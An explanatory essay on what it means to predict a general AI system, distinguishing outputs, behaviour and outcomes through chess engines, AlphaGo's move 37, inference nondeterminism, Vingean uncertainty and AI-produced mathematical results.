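# Predictability of Outputs from General Artificial Intelligence and Its Relation to Safety

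## What would it mean to predict an AI system?

Predictability is the extent to which someone can know ahead of time what an AI system will do. It matters for safety because people build problem-solving systems partly to get answers they could not find themselves, so a good system will regularly produce answers that nobody foresaw. This applies most of all to general intelligence, the ability to solve problems across many domains, including ones the designers never considered. Some writers think this unpredictability rules out safety. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks how anyone could control "something that we can neither understand nor predict". By contrast, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a proposal for a new research field, counts original and unpredictable outputs among the reasons for using AI. It suggests forecasting whether a result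 will be good, which does not require knowing what the result will be.

A fair amount of this disagreement comes down to what, exactly, someone is trying to predict.

### Four predictions about a chess program

An AI system's *output* is the particular thing it produces, such as a chess move, a proof, a design or a line of code. Its *behaviour* is the pattern across many outputs: what it aims at, which limits it keeps to and what kinds of action it takes. The *outcome* is the state of the world that its outputs bring about, which for a chess program is a win, a draw or a loss. *Search* is any process that considers candidate solutions and selects among them by some criterion. Programmers can write the criterion by hand, as they did for Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, or the system can learn it, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Searches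 also differ in how tightly they are limited.

Predicting a chess player's next move is difficult, and the best measurements of how difficult come from work on human players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a program that predicts which move a person of a given rating will play. On 884,049 positions from online games, it is right 57.1% of the time, the best result so far. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, since *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports an average of over 30 available moves per turn. Human players are easier to predict in one respect, because a program can learn the mistakes they typically make. A person would find a top engine's moves harder to predict, because guessing every one correctly would mean playing as well as the engine.

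Predicting a player's style is different from predicting individual moves, and in some ways easier. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier research in which a program learned to identify players from their games with high accuracy. But knowing who is playing helps surprisingly little in predicting the next move. In other earlier work that *Matilda* surveys, tuning a predictor to one person improved its accuracy by four to five percentage points, and only when it had at least 5,000 of that person's games to learn from. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an improvement of just 0.5% from such tuning and concludes that move accuracy is a poor measure of style. A predictor can therefore recognise a pattern across a player's moves and still be quite bad at predicting any single move.

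When a top chess engine plays a human, the winner is easy to predict, because the best engines are now far stronger than any person. When two engines play each other, we can only estimate the odds. Monroe and colleagues' design added over 100 points to the rating of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine. In the Elo system that chess uses, a 100-point lead gives an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-100/400})$, or about 0.64 per game, with a draw counting as half. This forecast is useful over a long match but weak for a single game.

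The safest prediction is that the engine will make only legal moves, because an ordinary engine generates a list of legal moves and picks from it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave Leela 1,500 positions, a third of them with pieces placed at random, and it played no illegal moves.

A spectator can therefore be ignorant of the next move, fairly sure of the result, and certain about the rules, all at once. (Being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what it will achieve has a name, Vingean uncertainty.)

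### Predictable by whom?

"Unpredictable" is also ambiguous because it depends on who is predicting and on their knowledge, tools and time. The move that baffles a spectator doesn't surprise someone running a copy of the same engine on a faster computer.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a definition. Take a family $F_b$ of predictors that share a budget $b$ of data, memory, computing power and so on. Each predictor $\hat p$ assigns probabilities to some result $v$ (the result in question is how good or safe the system's work turns out to be), and a scoring rule $S$ penalises it according to how far its forecast was from what happened. Unpredictability is then the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach:

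$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat p, v)\,]$$

The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but whose failures are not equally easy to predict. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can predict them and plan around them. Car C's failures depend on both bends and fog, so predicting them takes two pieces of information. For car E, neither piece seems to help much, so a passenger has to take a chance.

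The formula implies that a predictor with unlimited resources can bring $Q$ down to zero if the system involves no chance, but not otherwise. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is "70% heads", and its average squared error is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Practical AI systems surprise people for at least four reasons, and each has its own remedy.

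A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and then software picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

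A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked one large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at this setting and got 80 different answers, as it reported in a September 2025 technical post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The cause is rounding. On a computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1, so the order of addition matters. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and everything after that point may differ. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such swap, in which a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Across twelve set-ups, one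 small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

The two groups disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly not the cause, and that the order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling in the same batch. Its experiment supports this explanation. Once the engineers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all thousand answers were identical, though the change made the system slower (42 seconds against 26 in a separate test). Yuan and colleagues found that higher numerical precision also removed nearly all the variation. A fixed random seed and careful arithmetic can therefore nearly eliminate this source of variation, but operators do not always accept the slowdown. *How Much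 Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the same batch effect at temperature zero.

A modern model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, and a person who reads them learns nothing about what the model will do next. Interpretability research tries to remedy this by matching parts of a network to things people understand. For instance, Monroe and colleagues found features inside their chess networks that correspond to forks and pins, two standard tactics, but finding such features is far from enough to predict the next move.

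**A computation can be too long to follow even when its instructions are readable.** The original GPT-4 needed about 560 trillion arithmetic operations per token, by Aguirre's figures. A person doing one every five seconds would take about 90 million years to work out a single token by hand. Faster computers help, and so does a mathematical shortcut, if someone can find one. A tester can also run a copy of the system in a sealed test environment, but then the tester learns the answer by letting the system produce it.

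An AI system can be hard to predict because it is more skilled than the predictor. A chess grandmaster who has seen every move an engine has made, and has plenty of time to think, may still fail to guess its next move because the engine has found one that the grandmaster would not. A stronger predictor, such as a second engine of similar strength, helps. Without one, the grandmaster can still try to predict something easier, such as who will win.

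These reasons overlap in real systems, but separating them is useful because fixing one may not affect the others. For example, a company could remove all randomness from a superhuman engine, and its moves would surprise human opponents as much as before.

### Repeatable, and still unforeseeable

A program that always does the same thing can still be unpredictable. Pseudorandom number generators are the standard example. Such a program stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long string of digits, and the same seed always produces the same digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the usual cryptographic definition, in which no algorithm that lacks the seed and runs in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time can tell the string from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can guess the next digit noticeably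 better than chance. Cryptographers have not proved that generators this strong exist, but they rely on them every day.

In that case the observer lacks a secret, but prediction can be hard even when nothing is hidden. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. With five internal states and two symbols, the table has only ten entries. In 1989 two researchers found a machine of this size that starts on a blank tape and stops after 47,176,870 steps. The mathematician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove whether another such machine could run longer and still stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that none can, with a computer-checked proof covering 181,385,789 machines.

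One of those machines, called Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it settles into an endless loop. That is far too many steps to simulate one by one, but the collaboration still proved that the machine never halts. No general method exists for such proofs, and some machines with only six states may be beyond current mathematics.

Conversely, a system can be quite predictable in the respects that matter even if its outputs vary. The thousand Feynman answers came in 80 versions, but all of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, and they first differed in whether they used "Queens, New York" or "New York City".

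### How a general model comes to exist

Programmers write each rule of a conventional program, but the makers of a modern general model write comparatively little. They set up a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and train it. In the main stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. A score measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. This process repeats across a large share of all the good text ever written, which takes roughly $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ operations for models of the GPT-4 generation and its successors. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers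 and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

The makers choose the data, the scores and the shape of the network, but nobody at any stage types in what the model should reply to a given question. The model gets a broad range of abilities from the data, because text contains the products of many human tasks and predicting it well requires some ability at those tasks. Aguirre notes that GPT-4 developed many capabilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

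He draws the contrast with narrow AI in terms close to the ones above. A narrow system, built for a task like chess, has a predictable scope and predictable behaviour, and only its results can surprise. A general system can surprise in its scope, behaviour and results. When Pleiss and colleagues gave their randomly scattered chess positions to general language models in March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 51.6% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72.0%, compared with 0.2% and 2.2% in familiar opening positions. These figures need some care because the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings and counted badly written notation as illegal (a common fault in Claude's answers), and newer models have since come out. With GPT-5, more reasoning markedly reduced the illegal moves. But the contrast with Leela doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because Leela's program contains a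 list of legal moves and can choose only from that list. A general model answering in text has only a learned tendency to follow the rules, and someone has to measure how far that tendency extends.

Aguirre goes further and calls such systems unpredictable "in practice and even in principle". He also grants that engineers could, in principle, build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour, so his claim is best read as describing how companies build these models now.

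### What "safe" means

From here on, *safe* means that the chance of a system causing serious harm is acceptably low. How low is acceptable depends on the stakes, and people will disagree about it. The definition concerns outcomes, not whether anyone predicted the system's outputs.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes safety in two different ways within a few lines. The first description, borrowed from an earlier paper, is about minimising "harmful and *unexpected* results". Under it, an unforeseeable system already meets half the definition of unsafe, and a harm that everyone expected would not count. The second description, a "low risk of a negative incident", allows safety and predictability to vary separately, as they plainly can. A car whose brakes fail on every trip is dangerous, but it scores zero on the unpredictability formula because the prediction "the brakes will fail"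 is always right. A well-shuffled pack of cards is harmless, though it is close to unpredictable for everyone at the table.

Prediction can still make a system safer, because operators who can forecast when it is likely to do harm can decline to use it in those conditions. This is the main practical proposal in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. Operators may be able to forecast harm even when they cannot forecast the system's next output.

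## Must a general intelligence find solutions its designers did not anticipate?

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." If that is true of all machines, and if people always know what they have ordered, then no machine will find a solution that its designers did not anticipate.

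But people often don't know what they have ordered a machine to do, as Alan Turing pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He thought the view that machines can't surprise us came from a mistake philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

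Turing's surprises were fairly minor, since he could have avoided them by calculating more carefully. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, produced a more serious kind. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he described a program that scored positions using a weighted sum of 16 features, such as the balance of pieces. The program compared its initial score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. Samuel reported that a program could learn to beat its programmer in eight or ten hours of play.

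Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, took up this example in the journal *Science* in May 1960. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and worried that they might act so fast that human criticism would come too late. Samuel objected in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He allowed that a program might rewrite its own rules, or even design another machine, but only after someone had told it how.

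Samuel and Turing can both be right about the same program, because Samuel was making a claim about where a machine's outputs come from, while Turing was talking about what a person can foresee. Samuel had put in the rules of checkers and a procedure for adjusting weights, and everything the program did followed from those. He had not put in the moves, and he lost to the program because he did not know what they would be.

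### From the toaster to Deep Blue

In the 2014 chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky apply the point about foresight to general intelligence. They start with a toaster, which its designer builds by imagining what the heating element will do to a slice of bread. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind, so a toaster with a cloth in it keeps heating and may start a fire. Engineers design a nuclear reactor similarly, by imagining which valves and computers might fail and ensuring that none of these failures causes a catastrophe.

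Deep Blue could do more than its programmers had spelled out. They could not have written down a move for every position it might meet, because chess has far too many positions (about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal ones, by the computer scientist John Tromp's estimate). Even with a complete list of the moves they thought best, the machine would have played no better than they did, and they could not have beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So they gave up the ability to foresee particular moves, though they could still expect the moves to lead towards a win.

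Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to do both by watching. People have also walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum. A system this general will meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that its designers may be unable to specify good behaviour as a set of right actions, and will have to specify it by its consequences.

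Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008. Someone who launches a search still knows the question, even without knowing the answer in advance. Deep Blue's programmers could not say beforehand which move it would choose, but they had written the criterion for choosing it. He also argued that good answers surprise people because of the order in which we search. We consider likely-looking solutions first, and a creative solution is one that we would rate highly but reach late. An engineer in the age of the horse would have admired a car, but would have taken a long time to consider designs that burn fuel on board.

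In practice the question can shift too. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. Its first 650 ideas failed. Asked to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, which is a real result but not the one the staff member had requested. (A proof of the hypothesis itself came in November 2026.)

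A list of moves can outplay the people who compile it if they get the entries from a better player or from a computation. *Deep Blue* (2002), by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describes the lists their chess machine used. Grandmasters had chosen moves by hand for about 4,000 opening positions, and the machine had access to databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces. These databases are better than any human at the endings they cover.

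But this mostly moves the surprise earlier, to when the database is built. A computer builds an endgame database by working backwards from checkmate, which is itself a search, and the results have surprised experts. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's database showed that a king and two bishops can generally beat a king and knight, an ending chess players had long believed to be a draw.

### How strong is the "must"?

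The answer is trivially yes if "did not anticipate" only means that the designers did not foresee the solution. A general intelligence can by definition solve problems its designers never considered, and nobody anticipates the answer to a question they haven't thought of. A pocket calculator also meets this standard, since it multiplies pairs of numbers its designers never thought about, though any of them could have worked out the product by hand. A stricter standard, that nobody could have foreseen the solution, is much harder to meet, and whether a solution meets it again depends on who is predicting.

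There is a better argument for the "must", and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's remark about the list of moves is a special case of it. Suppose the designers could foresee every output of their system, using the time and tools they actually have. Then they could do as well as the system by writing down its predicted outputs and acting on them. If the system does better than they can, at least one of its outputs must have escaped them. (Whether anyone can turn this into a proof about AI in general is a separate matter.)

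I think the argument holds, but it proves less than people tend to assume.

A system that finds a solution its designers did not anticipate must produce at least one unforeseen output, but its other outputs can be predictable. A game-playing engine could make 39 moves that its programmer expected and win with a fortieth that the programmer did not expect.

It also needs two conditions. The domain has to be rich, meaning that it has too many possibilities to exhaust and better strategies keep turning up. Noughts and crosses fails because a child can learn all of it. Checkers, the game Samuel used, now comes close to failing because Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a program with their results can never lose.

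The other condition is that the system performs better than its designers could with their tools. Much of what a general model does doesn't meet this condition. If a user asks for a list of names in alphabetical order, or for the boiling point of water, the designers know what the answer should be because only one is correct. The same is true when the system's advantage is only speed or stamina. A program that checks a million invoices overnight outperforms any accountant, but an accountant who checked any one of them would expect the same result. Designers can also close part of the gap between their performance and the system's by using a second copy of it as a tool.

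A general intelligence must therefore find solutions its designers did not anticipate if it outperforms equipped designers at a rich task. Not everything it produces has to be unanticipated, and how often real systems meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Move 37

The most famous example comes from Go, a board game with more possible positions than chess. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention favoured a line closer to the edge. Some commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and took the match four games to one.

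AlphaGo contained a neural network trained on human games to predict a strong player's next move. This network estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. But the program also looked ahead from many candidate moves and estimated its chance of winning from the resulting positions, and these estimates favoured move 37.

The figure is a forecast of human play, so it measures how surprising the move was to someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a person. It does not show that the move was unpredictable. An engineer who had run a second copy of AlphaGo on the same position would probably have predicted it.

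A stronger player can fail to predict a weaker player's moves. In the fourth game, Lee played a move, number 78, to which AlphaGo had also assigned a probability of about one in 10,000, and he went on to win.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Surprising moves in Go overturn conventions, and in October 2026 AI systems similarly overturned a working assumption of theoretical computer science about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The problem gives a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, each involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether any assignment satisfies the whole list. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The best algorithm before October took about $1.307^n$, and since 2005 each improvement had changed the base only in the fourth decimal place or beyond.

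Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under it, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm runs, apart from a much smaller factor, in time

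$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any constant $c > 0$. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a similar algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input.

Gasarch called ETH "widely believed" in a draft that he wrote about two years earlier and later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and that it was "just my opinion". He regretted having no theorem to support the belief more firmly. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) taught students that exponential hardness seemed "a reasonable stronger conjecture" than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some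 problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

Confidence was lower in a stronger version of the hypothesis, which the disproof of ETH also refutes. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions this strong, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. His forecast held for a decade, and in a sense still holds, because an AI system produced the disproof.

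Gasarch's draft covered two other assumptions about how fast algorithms can get, and Anthropic's AI refuted both, though by tiny margins. One was that, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, no $O(n^{2-\epsilon})$-time algorithm can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers. The new algorithm takes $O(n^{1.9992})$ time.

This is good evidence that AI can find solutions its designers did not anticipate, since the whole field had missed them, but weaker evidence that nobody could have anticipated them. No theorem ruled out a faster algorithm. Two companies' models found one at about the same time, so a person with access to Anthropic's model in mid-October could have predicted the headline of OpenAI's announcement ten days before it appeared. Fortnow notes that within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof.

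The surprise was also narrow, because it gave no reason to change a forecast of how long a practical 3-SAT program would take to run in November 2026. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

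### Expected answers by unexpected routes

People can often guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question without knowing how to prove it. Computational Complexity (2018) lists several surprising proofs by human researchers, including a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, and says that the theorems themselves "surprised no one".

A recent case is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's AI proved it in work released on October 6, 2026. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove it for much of her career and had hoped for this result, but she found the proof strange. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she described a "completely new bizarre code" at its centre and called it "some alien craziness". Aaronson, also a computer scientist,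 had a similar experience with a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. AI proved it in November, and he was pleased to report in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that his prediction had been right.

Other guesses were wrong. Aaronson's colleagues had often told him with "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, was exactly 2. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4, as he recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). Aaronson had not predicted 9/4 either, and had doubted the consensus only because he saw no strong argument for it.

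These cases come from a heavily selected sample. The October 6 release contained 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems, but Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Predicting failure every time would have been right more than 90% of the time, but wrong about every problem the AI solved. By November, Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had "given up predicting what AI will prove next", although in the same paragraph he predicted that AI would not settle P versus NP on its own.

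### When models give the same answer

General models may behave differently outside mathematics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how language models respond to questions with many good answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had made to chatbots, and tested more than 70 models. In one experiment, they had each model answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, with sampling set to allow plenty of randomness. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale with a maximum of 1.

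In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river, and most of the others compared it to a weaver.

This counts against the idea that a general system must be surprising. These models can write about almost anything, yet a person who has seen a few of their metaphors can guess the next one. A high score on this measure does not imply that anyone could predict the exact output, because two texts can be close in meaning and differ in nearly every word.

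The study does less to weaken the argument from superior performance. A request for a metaphor has no agreed criterion of success, and the models mostly answered without trying many candidates and keeping the best. By contrast, the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis discarded 650 ideas before it made progress. The difference probably comes more from how much the models searched, and whether they could tell good answers from bad ones, than from how general they are.

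### Novel but learnable

A random process can produce endless surprises without solving anything. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of open-endedness that distinguishes such surprises from solutions. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, such as proofs, designs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts tries to predict a later one, $X_T$, with error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

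Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will fall further and further behind. For any time $t$ and any later artifact $T$, there is a still later one, $T'$, that is harder to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that seeing more of the history helps. For any $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A biased coin is not open-ended for someone who knows the bias, because the hundredth toss is exactly as hard to predict as the tenth. For the same reason, strong pseudorandom digits are not open-ended for anyone without the seed.

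Like unpredictability, open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student, who can find each design surprising and learn from it, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for a sufficiently advanced alien, which may already know them all.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that a superhuman general intelligence would have to be open-ended for human observers, which requires it to keep producing outputs they did not foresee, without end. The argument from superior performance supports only the weaker claim that such a system would produce at least one unforeseen output. A system could be better than every human at everything and still eventually stop producing anything new, and no finite record of surprises can show that they will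 continue forever.

Learnability is the easier half to look for, and Go provides some evidence. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. Moves like AlphaGo's were new to these players, and the players learned from them.

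It is less clear whether mathematicians can keep up. O'Donnell's simpler proof suggests that people can absorb the refutation of ETH quite quickly, but on October 7 Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs released the night before had yet been understood by anyone. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty, describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and reports asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Mathematicians will get better at anticipating this kind of work if they can keep up with it, but otherwise they will be in the position of the mouse, even when every proof is correct.

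## How do unpredictable outputs differ from unpredictable behaviour?

In another case of Vingean uncertainty, mathematicians may be unable to guess what an AI's next proof will look like but still be confident that it will be correct, if the system's earlier proofs held up. The proof is an output, and the tendency to produce correct proofs is part of the system's behaviour.

Vinge once tried to write a story about intelligence amplified beyond the human level. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that we would no longer understand the world once minds greater than ours existed. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, is named after him but rejects the idea that we can know nothing about such minds. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that the more we trust a chess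 program's strength, the surer we become of the final result and the less sure of the next move.

A strong chess player's next move is sometimes easier to predict than a beginner's. When a queen can be captured safely, a strong player will take it, but a beginner may not notice. Strength makes moves harder to predict mainly in positions where the predictor cannot find the best move.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

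Yudkowsky, an amateur who says he plays about two games of chess a year, illustrates the idea with Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". If someone asks him for either player's next move in a given position, he gives the same answer, the best move he can see, because he can't tell the two levels of skill apart. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change his guesses about moves, but it does change his forecast of the result, since he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. He couldn't describe any of those positions in detail, but the game can still prove his forecast wrong.

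Now suppose Kasparov is playing the amateur, who guesses each of Kasparov's moves correctly 30% of the time. If the game lasts 40 moves and the guesses are independent, the chance of foreseeing all of them is

$$0.3^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-21}$$

or about one in $10^{21}$. The amateur can meanwhile be 99% sure that Kasparov will win. Better guessing helps less than one might hope. At 57.1%, the rate at which Maia-3 predicts moves in online games, the chance of getting all 40 right is still only about one in five billion. (Real guesses aren't independent, but no realistic correction would bring these figures anywhere near 99%.)

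Some of this gap is the difference between a detailed forecast and a vague one. Nobody can predict each of 1,000 coin tosses, but anyone who knows a little statistics can be about 99% sure that between 459 and 541 will be heads. Coins have no intelligence, so being predictable overall but not in detail can't be what makes Kasparov special. The difference is in the basis for the confidence. The forecast for the coins follows from the 50% chance of heads on each toss, whereas the amateur's confidence that Kasparov will win does not follow from his guesses about Kasparov's moves.

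In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, a friend offers to drive him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will arrive. If the friend lived across town, the turns would all be different and he would be just as confident. An astronomer needs to know where a planet is now to predict where it will be next year, but Yudkowsky can predict where the drive will end without knowing where it starts, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

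### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses an imaginary chess opponent to show how little a forecast of moves can reveal about the result of a game. This opponent imitates Kasparov, while Arbital's version, called RandomBlue, imitates Deep Blue.

An amateur playing Deep Blue writes down a probability for each of its legal moves before it moves. She is a weak player, so she spreads her probabilities widely, but suppose they are well calibrated, meaning that moves she labels "10%" turn up about one time in ten. Calibration doesn't require any skill at chess. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and she gives each of them 5%, she is bound to be calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will happen. A useful forecast must also discriminate, by putting more probability on the moves that Deep Blue goes on to play.

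RandomBlue has no chess knowledge of its own. In each position, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities the amateur would have assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves. If she gave a pawn move a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time.

Her forecast for the next move in any position is therefore the same for both opponents, but she correctly expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has only the skill that she put into her forecasts, and it plays the best move she can see only some of the time, whereas she always plays it. Even if she gives terrible moves a total probability of only 1% per turn, RandomBlue has a $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%, chance of playing at least one of them in a 40-move game.

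The two opponents also give her opposite reasons to care about a surprise. Suppose she gives a move, $z$, a probability of 2%, and her opponent plays it. Deep Blue chooses the move with the highest estimated value, so if $V(m)$ is its estimate for move $m$, its choice tells her that

$$V(z) > V(m) \quad \text{for every other legal move } m$$

This includes the move she thought was best. She had probably underrated $z$, and her position is worse than she believed. When RandomBlue plays $z$, she learns only that it randomly picked a move she had good reason to think was bad, so her chances have improved.

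The inference is only as reliable as her belief about which opponent she is facing. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver recounts a story from Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers. Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match, a bug left the machine unable to choose a move, and a fail-safe made it play one at random. Kasparov won that game, but he could not explain the move and took it for a sign of very deep calculation. That conclusion would have been right if Deep Blue had chosen the move, but for that turn he was playing RandomBlue.

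### Why the two forecasts can disagree

It may seem impossible for identical forecasts of the moves to go with opposite forecasts of the result, because the moves determine the result. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, it would be impossible. Suppose the amateur has decided in advance how she will reply in every position. Let $p(m_t \mid h_t)$ be the probability she gives to her opponent's move $m_t$ after the game so far, $h_t$. Multiplying these gives the probability of a complete game, and adding up the games that her opponent wins, a set $W$, gives

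$$P(\text{opponent wins}) = \sum_{g \in W} \prod_t p(m_t \mid h_t)$$

The move forecasts are the only terms on the right-hand side that depend on the opponent. If they are the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue in every position, the chance of winning must also be the same. A reasoner who could do this sum would see that her forecasts described a weak player. But she would know from Deep Blue's record that it was strong, so she would shift her probabilities towards the strong moves, which she could identify.

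Nobody can do the sum, because with 30 options per turn for 40 turns, the opponent's choices alone allow about $10^{59}$ sequences. The amateur instead forecasts the result from Deep Blue's record and what its programmers built it to do, and she never reconciles this forecast with her forecasts of the moves. In Arbital's terms, she lacks logical omniscience, because she doesn't know everything that follows from what she knows. Turing accused philosophers of overlooking this limitation.

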